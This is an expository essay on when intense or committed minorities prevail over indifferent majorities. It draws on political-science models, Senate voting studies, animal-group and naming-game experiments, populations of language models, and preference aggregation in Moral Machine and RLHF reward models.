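All of this assumes that candidates know whose votes would change. In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022), candidates know which option each voter prefers but not how strongly. Anyone can exaggerate when asked, so people who do care spend money or time to prove it, for example by donating, volunteering or sitting through public meetings.

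Hill defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. This fits the theory, because voters weigh the policy against those other considerations when deciding how to vote. But as with vote budgets, someone with a lot at stake on every issue gets no extra influence.

The model has three voters, two who want A and one who wants B. Each voter's preference has a strength of either 1 or some higher number, and only that voter knows which. The voters first choose how much to spend on political action. The candidates see this spending and commit to A or B, and then everyone votes, partly for reasons unrelated to the policy. Candidates who want as many votes as possible back B if they think its supporter feels at least as strongly as the other two combined.

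Suppose the higher strength is 6 and each voter has a 25% chance of having it. In one equilibrium, voters who feel strongly each spend 0.5625 and the others spend nothing. The candidates back B only if its supporter spends and neither of the other two voters does. The chance that neither of them spends is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A lukewarm supporter of B who spent 0.5625 to appear intense would gain exactly that much on average, so they have no reason to pretend. An intense supporter gains 6 × 0.5625 = 3.375 on average, or about 2.8 after subtracting the amount spent.

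Hill describes two other equilibria. If fewer than about 29% of people feel strongly, there can be one in which only the minority ever acts. This requires the cost of acting to be at least 1, the most a lukewarm supporter could gain. If more than half of people feel strongly, there can be one in which part of the majority never acts and relies on the rest to act.

Costly action always leaves the majority worse off. For all three voters together, Hill finds that the first equilibrium beats a system without costly action only if the higher strength is more than 5. With a strength of 6, the signals change the result about 14% of the time. When they do, B's supporter gains 6 and the other two voters lose 1 each, so the average benefit is 0.56. The voters' effort uses up an average of 0.42 in total, which leaves 0.14. Adding up strengths would favour B whenever the higher strength is above 2.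 Between 2 and 5, the minority deserves to win by that standard, but the effort of proving it outweighs the benefit of winning.

Large groups create another difficulty, because each member would rather let the others write the letters. Hill preserves the equilibrium by assuming that candidates treat a group as lukewarm if even one member fails to act. No real politician reasons like this, so the model needs another explanation for why people in large groups take part.

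Hill also suggests that people might show intensity by supporting a disreputable candidate or endorsing a conspiracy theory, because doing so is embarrassing. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any strange political behaviour has a downside for somebody.

### The stem cell case

Hill (2022) develops the theory in a book, *Frustrated Majorities*. The chapter *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (2022) covers one of the book's two main case histories, federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Hill finds evidence that majorities supported this funding in the early 2000s, yet federal policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. President George W. Bush allowed only very limited funding in 2001. In July 2006 he used the first veto of his presidency to block a bill that would have eased the limits (PBS NewsHour, *President Bush Vetoes Stem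 Cell Bill*). President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

The polls only partly support this account, because the majority looks lukewarm but the minority doesn't look especially intense. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* reports that in 2005, 53% of Americans wanted looser restrictions or none, while 43% wanted to keep the restrictions or end funding altogether. Only 12% were following the issue very closely.

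In another 2005 survey that Gallup cites, 58% of the public favoured research using stem cells from embryos and 31% opposed it. Strong supporters made up 27% of the public and strong opponents 18%. Opponents were somewhat more likely to feel strongly (58% of them did, compared with 47% of supporters). But supporters outnumbered opponents among people with strong views and among people with mild ones, so they have the larger total however much extra weight we give to a strong answer. Hill could reply that saying "strongly" to a pollster takes no effort, and that opponents may have been more willing to vote on the issue.

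The majority may not have been on the losing side throughout. When Bush announced his policy in 2001, 60% of Americans favoured it. Levin (2008) reports that one campaign group claimed seven in ten Americans wanted to remove the restrictions, while the Catholic bishops cited a poll in which six in ten opposed funding. When people hardly follow an issue, which side has the majority may depend on how the pollster words the question.

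The timing also fits poorly with an electoral explanation. A majority approved of Bush's plan in 2001, when he could still hope for re-election. By 2006 a majority wanted looser rules, but he couldn't run again. Congress, whose members could, passed the bill even though his party controlled both houses. Electoral motives may still have mattered, since a president cares about his party. The Christian Century reported that some analysts saw the veto both as an act of conscience and as a way to keep the support of conservative Christians. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, had angered many of them by supporting wider funding. According to Lyons, in *Public Backs Federal Funding for New Stem Cell Research*, Frist then wasn't invited to a rally, though he had been an honoured speaker at the previous one.

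### What the reviewers said

Three political scientists who reviewed the book together thought the model was well built but doubted that it described real politics. Candidates often misjudge what voters want, perhaps because they infer it from the same letters, calls and donations that Hill treats as signs of intensity. If 8 of the ten write to a senator and 4 of the ninety do, the senator gets twice as many letters for B as against it. The senator may then back B in the belief that most people want it.

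The reviewers also found it odd that Hill's candidates know everyone's position but not how strongly they hold it. They thought the reverse might be closer to the truth, since actions that take money or effort are easy to see. In that case minorities could still win, but Hill's reassuring conclusion that such victories are no great threat to democracy would be in doubt. They asked how to compare the money given in a donation with the effort of writing an email, what to conclude about people who lack the means to do either, and whether the theory can predict a minority's victory or only explain it afterwards.

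In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill defends the assumption that candidates know what voters want because it helps show that a candidate will sometimes back B even when certain that the majority wants A. This remains true if the candidate also knows exactly how strongly everyone feels. Hill concedes that the book doesn't explore what happens when candidates are unsure what voters want. He adds that he doesn't necessarily think frustrated majorities are a good thing, and that harm to bystanders, for example from a violent protest, would reduce any gain in welfare.

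The reply shows that a well-informed politician might side with a minority. The model can't show whether the politicians who do so are well informed.

Hill's article addresses ability to pay by noting that a dollar matters less to the rich, so a billionaire must give more than a poor person to show the same intensity. Donations can show intensity in this way only if candidates discount large donations from rich people, which would take unusual self-restraint.

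### Senators before an election

The best evidence that intense minorities move politicians comes from the US Senate. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) studies senators' votes on guns, the environment and abortion. In 2017 Gallup surveys, fewer than 3% of Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem, fewer than 2% named gun control and fewer than 0.5% named abortion.

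In their model, a politician has personal views but also wants to be re-elected, and voters remember recent decisions better than old ones. For simplicity, they assume the majority doesn't care about the issue at all, which leaves two minorities, one on each side. The politician gains votes by siding with whichever minority has the larger product of size and intensity. A politician who disagrees with that minority may vote according to conscience early in the term and switch as the election approaches.

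Whether the politician switches depends on the size of the minority. In the earlier example, 80% of B's supporters and about 4% of A's would change their vote over the issue. Suppose a decision early in the term moves only a quarter as many votes, and a senator who prefers A would give up to 2 votes to support A.

| Size of the minority out of 100 | Net votes from backing B early in the term | Net votes from backing B near the election | What the senator does |
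|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Backs A throughout |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | Backs A, then B |
| 20 | 3.1 | 12.4 | Backs B throughout |

A senator who never switches may therefore be ignoring a small minority or obeying a large one.

Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years. On any given vote, Bouton and colleagues can therefore compare senators in the last two years of their terms with those further from re-election. They also compare each senator's votes at different times, in case certain senators happened to be near re-election whenever an issue came up. To avoid choosing the votes themselves, they used lists of votes from a gun owners' group, an environmental group and an anti-abortion group.

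| Issue | Votes studied | Who shifts near an election | Comparing different senators | Comparing the same senator over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15 (1994–2012) | Democrats, towards gun rights | 7 to 8.5 points | About 10 points |
| Environment | 397 (1971–2012) | Republicans, towards regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Abortion | 51 (1997–2012) | Neither party | No clear shift | No clear shift |

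The model predicts this pattern. Bouton and colleagues argue that gun owners and environmentalists have no equally determined opponents, while abortion has intense minorities of similar strength on both sides. Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast 11 votes on guns in their data. He sided with gun owners once, in 2008, on the only one of those votes held in the last two years of a term.

The effects are small compared with the gap between the parties. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, and the shift among Democrats was about a fifth of that gap. On the environment, the shift among Republicans was about a twentieth of the party gap. The gun estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 15 votes. In the simplest comparison between senators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 15 points.

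Senators who had no election to worry about, because they were retiring or had won their last race by more than about 42 points, didn't clearly change their votes. This supports the idea that re-election is the motive, but the gun data include only 14 senators of each kind, so a sizeable shift could easily have gone unnoticed.

Bouton and colleagues measured the size of the gun minority by subscriptions to two gun magazines. Democrats shifted on guns only in states with a moderate number of subscribers, and Republicans shifted on the environment only where membership of green groups was moderate. This pattern is harder to explain away than a simple link between a group's size and its influence.

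On the environment, however, the intense minority may have been pushing Republicans towards the majority's view. In a 2017 poll that the study cites, only 35% of Americans would have put economic growth ahead of protecting the environment. Both results show that an intense minority can move senators, but only the gun result shows it moving them away from what most people say they want.

### Other reasons why the minority might win

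In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about 90% of Americans wanted more background checks on people buying guns, but in April 2013 an amendment to expand the checks failed in the Senate. President Obama asked, "How can something have 90% support and yet not happen?" He answered that the other 10% stay focused on the issue at election time. The vote is Hill's second case history, and its outcome has several competing explanations.

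In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of what the group wins. Suppose a campaign costs 15 and would decide the issue. Any one of the ten would pay for it alone, since winning is worth 20 to each. The ninety would need at least 15 people to contribute, and each would be tempted to leave it to the others.

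The National Rifle Association (NRA), with four million members, is a large group. Olson explains large organisations by the benefits they offer only to members, and the NRA does send its members a magazine, which Bouton and colleagues used to measure the gun minority. His theory helps to explain why gun owners have a strong organisation and supporters of gun control have had weaker ones. It also explains why people in large groups take part, which Hill's model does not. But an organisation doesn't grow and shrink with each senator's term, so its strength alone can't explain why the same senator votes differently near an election.

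Money is another candidate. Hill, in *Majoritarian Politics and Minority Interests* (2022), considers it incomplete to blame special interests or the failings of voters. Bouton and colleagues point out that lobbyists spend only about 2% as much on gun regulation as on finance or health. That comparison proves little, because a small sum may be enough if the other side spends almost nothing. The better evidence is in a blog post about an earlier version of the study, where Bouton, Conconi and colleagues report that senators who received more from gun-rights groups were more likely to vote their way. Senators still shifted towards gun rights near an election after the researchers took these contributions into account. Money seems to matter, then, but it doesn't account for the timing. (Advertising that groups pay for themselves is harder to rule out, since it also peaks before elections.)

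The Senate's rules mattered in 2013. A majority of senators voted for the amendment, but it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. Under simple majority rule, it would have passed the Senate despite the intense minority's opposition. The filibuster helps whoever wants to keep things as they are, so it helps gun owners block new laws but makes it harder for environmentalists to pass them. Like Olson's theory, the filibuster can explain who won but not why individual senators switched.

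Bouton and colleagues say that their estimates from 1993–2010 would have correctly predicted the votes of 93 out of 99 senators on the amendment, but guessing that every Democrat would vote for it and every Republican against it would have been right 91 times. The exceptions are more informative, because three of the four Democrats who opposed the amendment for reasons other than procedure held seats that were up for election the following year.

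Finally, the polls may have overstated support. One way to check is to let people vote on the issue by itself. In November 2014, about 59% of voters in Washington State approved background checks on private gun sales, a comfortable majority but far below 90%. Two years later, Maine's voters narrowly rejected a similar measure.

These votes don't settle how many people wanted the checks. Bouton and colleagues note that people with intense preferences are more willing to go to the trouble of voting and getting a measure onto the ballot, and that a measure's wording can affect the result. Some people who told a pollster they supported the checks may have stayed at home, and others may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments against a specific law. Some of the 90% probably never had a firm preference, which would make their support easier for a senator to ignore.

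## Groups that settle on an option without a vote

Shoals of fish, friends choosing a restaurant and towns settling on a name for something new can all reach agreement without a vote. The members adjust to each other until they are all doing the same thing. Nobody adds up votes or strengths of preference, and nobody has to face an election afterwards, as a senator who ignores an inattentive majority does. A minority can prevail in these groups too, though not always because its members care more.

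### Fish that want to go different ways

Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, simulated animals that move together towards one of two targets. Each animal avoids collisions, and otherwise moves towards its neighbours and turns to match their direction. A parameter, ω, sets how strongly each animal heads for its own preferred target relative to following its neighbours.

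Suppose an animal's neighbours are heading at right angles to its target, and their influence has a strength of 1. An animal with an ω of 0.3 then veers about 17 degrees towards its target, and one with an ω of 0.42 veers about 23 degrees, but both stay with the group.

In the main simulations, six animals with an ω of 0.3 want one target and five animals want the other. If the five have the same ω or a lower one, the group usually goes where the six want. As their ω rises above 0.3, the five win more often, and by 0.4 they control the group. The minority can win because the animals tend to follow the direction that looks most popular nearby, and a few that hardly turn make their direction look more popular than it is.

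Couzin and colleagues then added animals with no preference. When the five had an ω of 0.4 or 0.42, the six regained control. An animal with no preference copies the direction that most of its neighbours take, so it tends to follow the six, who outnumber the five. Each newcomer that joins the six also makes their lead more visible to the next. As the number of newcomers grows, the effect peaks and then fades, because random movement eventually overwhelms the influence of both groups. In a simplified version of the model, some minorities have preferences so strong that they prevail however many newcomers are added.

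The total pull of the six is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, and the five exceed it once their ω is above 0.36. If ω measured what each animal stood to gain, the five should win at 0.4 under a controller that weights by strength, and the newcomers would replace that result with the majority-rule result. Couzin and colleagues call this outcome democratic, but stress that the process works against any strong minority preference, however good the minority's target is.

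To test the prediction, the researchers trained six golden shiners, a schooling fish, to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Shiners naturally like yellow, so the five had the stronger preference without extra training. When only the trained fish were present, the five dictated where the group went. With 5 or 10 untrained fish present, the group increasingly went to blue. The researchers ran 18 trials with each group size, and the trend was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.018). The untrained fish helped the blue majority even though they presumably liked yellow a little too.

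A second set of trials is evidence against the possibility that the untrained fish just made the outcome more random, which would also hurt a minority that had been winning. With six fish trained to yellow and five to blue, the majority won 12 of 18 trials with no untrained fish, 16 of 18 with five and 11 of 18 with ten. Added randomness should have pulled the number of wins steadily towards 9, but it rose before it fell. So few trials could still miss a modest effect.

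### Why this reverses the usual expectation

Earlier writers, including Mancur Olson, had argued that people without firm preferences leave a group open to manipulation by a determined few, because they have nothing of their own to defend. Couzin had assumed the same about animals, according to Live Science's *Democracy May Depend on the Ignorant*. In the simulations, the indifferent are also easy to lead, but they respond to how many neighbours are going each way, and a fish with a strong preference counts no more than any other.

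The result for fish may not carry over to politics. A fish can see roughly how many of its neighbours are heading each way, while a citizen may hear mostly from the people who write letters and hold rallies. Bystanders who copy what they hear most often would then add to the minority's influence.

The newcomers have no preference at all and join a group that already contains a majority with one, so they also differ from the "indifferent majority" of the political literature. If nobody opposes the minority, the indifferent follow it. In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021) mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others that had no preference. The group reached an equally firm consensus whatever the mix, and it chose the scented shelter faster and more often when more of its members preferred that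 shelter.

People behave similarly. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, moving groups with a few informed members succeeded more often and agreed faster than groups with none. The informed members were more willing to move away from the centre of the group.

### The naming game

In Couzin's model, an animal with a stronger preference is also harder to sway, so it is impossible to tell which of the two matters. The naming game separates them, because nobody in it gains anything from one option rather than the other. The members only need to end up using the same name for something. In the version with two names, A and B, each round has four steps:

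1. The computer picks two members at random, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a name they currently use, choosing at random if they use both.
3. If the listener already uses that name, both of them drop the other one.
4. If the listener doesn't use it yet, they add it to the one they have.

A listener who uses only name B and hears name A will use both. If they hear A again before hearing B, they drop B. Without stubborn members, the name that starts with more users wins, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on these models.

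*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a group in which committed members use only A and never change, while everyone else starts with B. In this model, the outcome changes abruptly when the committed share passes 9.789%.

Below that figure, the group gets stuck. The committed members keep teaching people A, and the many B users keep talking them out of it. If *p* is the committed share and *z*² is the share of the group that uses only B, these two flows balance when

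*z*³ − (2 − *p*/2)*z* + 1 + *p*/2 = 0.

The largest solution between 0 and 1 gives the point where the group stalls. With 5% committed, about 89% of the group still uses only B at that point. Just below the threshold, about 65% does. Above the threshold, the equation has no solution in that range, so the group keeps moving towards A until everybody uses it.

A lucky run of meetings will eventually tip any finite group, even a stalled one, but the wait can be enormous. Below the threshold, the wait grows exponentially with group size, so doubling the group roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, doubling the group adds only a fixed amount of time.

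If the ten in the running example were committed, they would be 10% of the group, just above the threshold. In a group of only 100, though, the threshold is not sharp. Xie and colleagues found that with nine committed members, the group tends to hover near either the stalled mixture or a complete switch to A.

The ten would win whether their strength of preference was 20 or zero. The model also leaves out the ninety's preference and gives them no committed members. Xie and colleagues say it suits situations in which people lose little by changing their minds or do so without much thought. They cite the American civil rights movement as a precedent because it began shortly after the Black share of the population passed 10%. This is weak support, since not everyone in that 10% was a committed activist.

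Small changes in the rules also shift the 10% figure. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that the threshold falls to about 7% if only the listener updates after a conversation. *The Emergence of Consensus* reports thresholds from 10% to 40% if some members are more committed than others.

### An experiment with people

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

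The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same new name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other members switched to the new name. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%, and in one case failure and success were separated by a single confederate.

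The confederates had nothing to gain from their name, so they were committed to it without preferring it intensely. The participants had no reason to prefer the old name either, but they cared about matching their partners and lost money each time a partner used the new name.

Centola and colleagues note that their result disagrees with the 10% threshold. The likely reason is that people have longer memories than members of the naming game, who can drop a name after hearing the other one twice. In Centola and colleagues' own model, people use whichever name would have earned them the most in their recent encounters, and a memory of about 12 encounters fits the participants' behaviour well. Someone with that memory switches if more than half of their last 12 partners used the new name. If 25% of the group is committed and nobody else has switched yet, about 1.4% of people meet this condition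 at any time, which is enough to start a cascade. If 10% is committed, about one person in 20,000 meets it.

In this model, the threshold is 24.3% with larger groups and more time. It is lower if people have short memories, and it stays well below half even if they remember more than 100 encounters. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, a 2026 paper on similar models, cites later experiments from 2021 in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point.

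The ten would therefore fail in a group like this, however stubborn they were. The experiment also had no members who liked the old name. Centola and colleagues simulated people biased towards it and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but they didn't test this with participants.

### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with copies of a language model in place of people. The prompt described a game with one partner, in which matching choices earned 100 points and different choices lost 50, and listed the copy's last few rounds. It didn't mention a wider population, but each population still settled on a single letter as its shared name.

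A copy with no history picked each of the two available letters, Q and M, about equally often. But populations of all four models settled on M more often than Q, and two of them did so in all 40 runs. The preference for M appeared only once the copies had a history. A copy of Llama 3.1 that had mismatched twice, playing M and then Q, went back to M 85% of the time. One that had mismatched twice playing Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A group can therefore favor one option even when each member looks indifferent if tested alone.

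This leaning had a large effect on how many committed copies it took to overturn an established letter:

| Model | Size of population | Committed copies needed to overturn M | Committed copies needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any pressure. In Llama 2 populations, those promoting another letter had to make up two thirds of the group to overturn M. These figures are rough because they come from 10 runs per condition, and only 3 for Llama 3. But the differences are too large for a single threshold to fit every case, and the result depends on which letter the minority promotes as well as on its size.

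Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. When the researchers described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models they asked all took it for a two-player game. If models repeated their first successful choice, a population of them would never agree, because different pairs succeed with different letters. They would also stick with an established letter, so a committed minority could never overturn that letter.

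This shows that the models weren't just repeating the advice they gave Barrie and Törnberg. They could still have been applying a slightly more complex lesson from the same literature, such as copying your partner after a failure, which would let a committed minority win. The objection matters a great deal if the results are used to draw conclusions about people, but less if the question is how groups of language models behave, since their training will affect their behavior wherever they are used.

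Later work suggests that language model agents are poor stand-ins for people here. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models. In one run, six committed agents in a population of 24 (25%, the same share that succeeded with people) overturned the established name after 162 interactions, or 13 to 14 per agent. But the study could estimate a threshold for only seven of the models, and none of those thresholds fell between 21% and 25%.

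### Taleb's inflexible few

In *The Most Intolerant Wins*, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that a much smaller group can be enough. He claims that if a certain kind of intransigent minority reaches 3% or 4% of the population, everyone else will have to submit to its preferences. For example, people who keep kosher won't eat food that isn't, but most other people will happily eat kosher food, so a supplier may find it simplest to make everything kosher. Evslin (2018), in *The Most Intolerant Wins*, a blog post on Taleb's book, adds that many airlines serve no peanuts because a few passengers are dangerously allergic and everyone else can do without.

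The argument has two conditions. Giving in must cost the majority little, and the minority must be spread fairly evenly among everyone else.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers and earns $1 from each before any extra costs. Ten will buy only product B, and the other ninety will buy either product A or B. B costs slightly more per customer to supply than A, and stocking both has a fixed cost.

| Extra cost of B per customer | Cost of stocking both | Profit from A only | Profit from B only | Profit from both |
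|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $8 | $90 | **$95** | $91.50 |
| 5 cents | $3 | $90 | $95 | **$96.50** |
| 30 cents | $8 | **$90** | $70 | $89 |
| 30 cents | $3 | $90 | $70 | **$94** |

Taleb's rule describes only the first row. Switching everyone to B has to cost less than losing the ten, which here means less than 10 cents extra per customer. In general, the extra cost as a share of the profit per customer must be smaller than the minority's share of the customers. A 3% minority can set the rule if B costs less than 3 cents extra, and a 0.1% minority can if B costs almost nothing extra, so 3% or 4% is not a special threshold. Stocking both products must also cost more than giving B to the ninety people who don't need it.

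Nearly all of the ninety must be flexible as well. If the shop in the first row lost just four of them by not stocking A, it would do better to stock both.

Kosher food provides a test, because the same people refuse both drinks and meat that aren't kosher. Making a soft drink kosher costs little, and many ordinary brands are kosher. Kosher meat is noticeably more expensive because it requires special slaughter and supervision. Most American supermarkets therefore sell ordinary meat to most of their customers, and stores with enough demand put kosher meat on a separate shelf. The minority is just as inflexible and spread out as it is for soft drinks, but it doesn't determine which meat everyone else is sold.

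The second condition fails when the minority lives in one place. Suppose there are ten shops like the one in the first row, with 100 customers each. If each shop has ten customers who insist on B, all ten shops sell only B. If all 100 of these customers instead live near one shop, that shop sells only B and the other nine sell only A. Some strictly Orthodox neighbourhoods in Jerusalem close their streets to traffic on the Sabbath, while people drive in much of the rest of the city.

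### More people who don't mind

Strength of preference affects the shop's decision only through what people refuse to buy, so someone with a deadly allergy and someone with a mild but unbreakable habit have the same effect on its profit. The naming game leaves out strength of preference entirely. Only Couzin's model includes it directly, but a single number represents both a strong preference and a reluctance to give way. Fish like Mr. Smith, who badly wants to stay in but will go along with the others, would lose despite their strong preference.

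Adding people with no preference can also change the outcome in these groups when it wouldn't change an election. If 200 indifferent people join the running example and abstain, the vote is still 90 to 10. In the naming game, ten committed members out of 300 are about 3%, far below the threshold, so the old name survives. With 200 additional flexible customers, the shop makes more profit by stocking both products ($291.50) than by stocking B alone ($285), so the ten can still buy B but no longer decide what everyone else gets.

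## Machines trained on pooled human preferences

A company that wants a machine to act on people's values can't ask them about every case the machine will face. It usually collects judgements on a sample of cases, fits a model to those judgements and applies the model to the rest. The training method then serves as a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Averaging people's priorities

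In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to turn each person's answers into a preference vector, a list of numbers showing how much weight the person puts on each feature of an outcome. The car would score the possible outcomes using the average of everyone's vectors and choose the one with the highest score.

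Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this method with two groups, each made up of people with the same preferences. Suppose that 70% of people care only about saving pedestrians and 30% care only about saving passengers. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average across everyone is (0.7, 0.3). The car saves three passengers rather than one pedestrian, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7. But it saves one pedestrian rather than two passengers, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 is less than 0.7.

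Feffer and colleagues measure a group's influence by the share of disputes it wins, where a dispute is a pair of outcomes that the two groups rank differently. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* gives a formula for the minority's share when the comparisons are spread evenly in direction:

(angle between the majority's vector and the average)/(angle between the two groups' vectors).

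In this example, the average is about 23 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. If the groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 12.5%. The minority therefore wins a smaller share of disputes than its 30% share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Feffer and colleagues give every vector a length of 1, but a longer vector would represent a stronger preference. If the minority's vector were (0, 3), the average would be (0.7, 0.9), and the minority would win about 58% of the disputes.

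| Angle between the groups | Share of comparisons they dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins with equal lengths | Disputes it wins with a vector three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 56% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 58% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 67% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Averaging vectors weights preferences by strength, because the car follows the group with the larger total at stake in each dispute. If the vectors have equal length, the 30% win a dispute when each of them cares more than 7/3 times as much about it as each of the 70%. The 26% of disputes they win are therefore the ones that matter most to them relative to the majority. Feffer and colleagues' complaint that this share is less than proportional is fair if control should depend on a group's size, but not if it should depend on how strongly its members care.

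In the running example, if the two groups' vectors are at right angles, the ten would win about 7% of disputes when all the vectors have the same length, and about 73% when theirs are 20 times as long. They would win exactly half when theirs are 9 times as long, which is also the threshold for winning the sum.

However, the car may be unable to learn the vectors' lengths, because a person who always chooses consistently would give the same answers if every number in their vector were 20 times as large. Setting every length to 1 is therefore a kind of normalisation and has the same drawbacks as the other kinds.

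### When people misstate their priorities

Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if each group can report any vector of length 1. The majority can always choose a report that gives the average exactly the majority's preferred direction. In the example, the minority reports its true vector, (0, 1), and the majority reports about (0.90, −0.43), as if it considered a passenger's death an advantage. Since 0.7 × −0.43 cancels 0.3 × 1, passengers get no weight in the car's decisions.

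Neither group can then do better by changing its report, so the outcome is stable. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever a stable outcome exists in pure strategies, meaning that neither group picks its report at random. For a 30% minority, such an outcome exists if the groups' true vectors are less than about 155 degrees apart. If the groups are more opposed than that, each always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. The threshold falls as the minority grows, to about 125 degrees for a 45% minority.

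The limit on length matters because if people could also report how long their vectors were, both groups would claim the longest length allowed and neither would gain an advantage. The same thing happens when a controller simply asks people how much they care.

It is also unclear how many people would make the effort to skew their answers. The majority has to know what the minority will report and tilt its own answers by about 25 degrees. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members can do this without colluding, but they do need to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Someone answering dilemmas about a car on a website probably knows neither.

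Taking the median of each number instead of the average removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person's vector at random, as in a random ballot, also removes that incentive and gives the minority a 30% chance of winning.

### Choosing between two answers

Companies train chatbots with a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The company fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

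A choice between answers shows which one someone prefers but not by how much. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that choosing doesn't let people separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. A reward model trained on these choices therefore can't apply Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of how pooling preferences can harm an intense minority. A company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which makes its answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who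 need the grant.

In the running example, ten low-income students gain 20 each from an answer that mentions the grant (B), and ninety others gain 1 each from one that doesn't (A). If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 90% of the comparisons. The reward model that best fits these choices scores A higher than B by log 9, or about 2.2. With two answers and consistent choices, this gap depends only on how many people prefer each answer, not how strongly. A chatbot that simply maximises the score never mentions the grant.

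This conflict is partly avoidable because a chatbot, unlike a government deciding whether to build a bridge, can give different people different answers. If it knew which students had low incomes, it could mention the grant only to them.

### When there are more answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a reward model is trained on comparisons of many answers by people with different preferences, it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. Their proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

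A Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Add nine more answers to the example:

| Group | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| The ten | B, the nine new answers, A |
| The ninety | A, B, the nine new answers |

A wins 90% of its comparisons with each other answer. B wins 10% against A but 100% against each of the nine others. B's average is therefore 91%, so the reward model scores it highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

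The ten win because they rank B ten places above A, while the ninety rank A only one place above B, and 10 × 10 is more than 90 × 1. The number of places between two answers is a poor substitute for strength of preference because it depends on which other answers are in the data. With the same rankings, the ten would win even if they barely cared which answer was chosen.

The ten could even win by lying. If they really think A is second best, A wins comfortably when everyone answers honestly, but the ten can reverse that result by always choosing the other nine answers over A. The ninety can retaliate by doing the same to B.

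Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average gains from choices like these. With two answers, for example, ninety choices for A and ten for B look the same whether the ten people's preference has a strength of 20 or 1. Choices do give the right order if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every answer, but a small group with a lot at stake on one answer breaks that condition.

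They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", so they don't conclude that designers should always look for the largest total, even though doing so in the grant example would help students who need it. Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, so that designers can see where people disagree.

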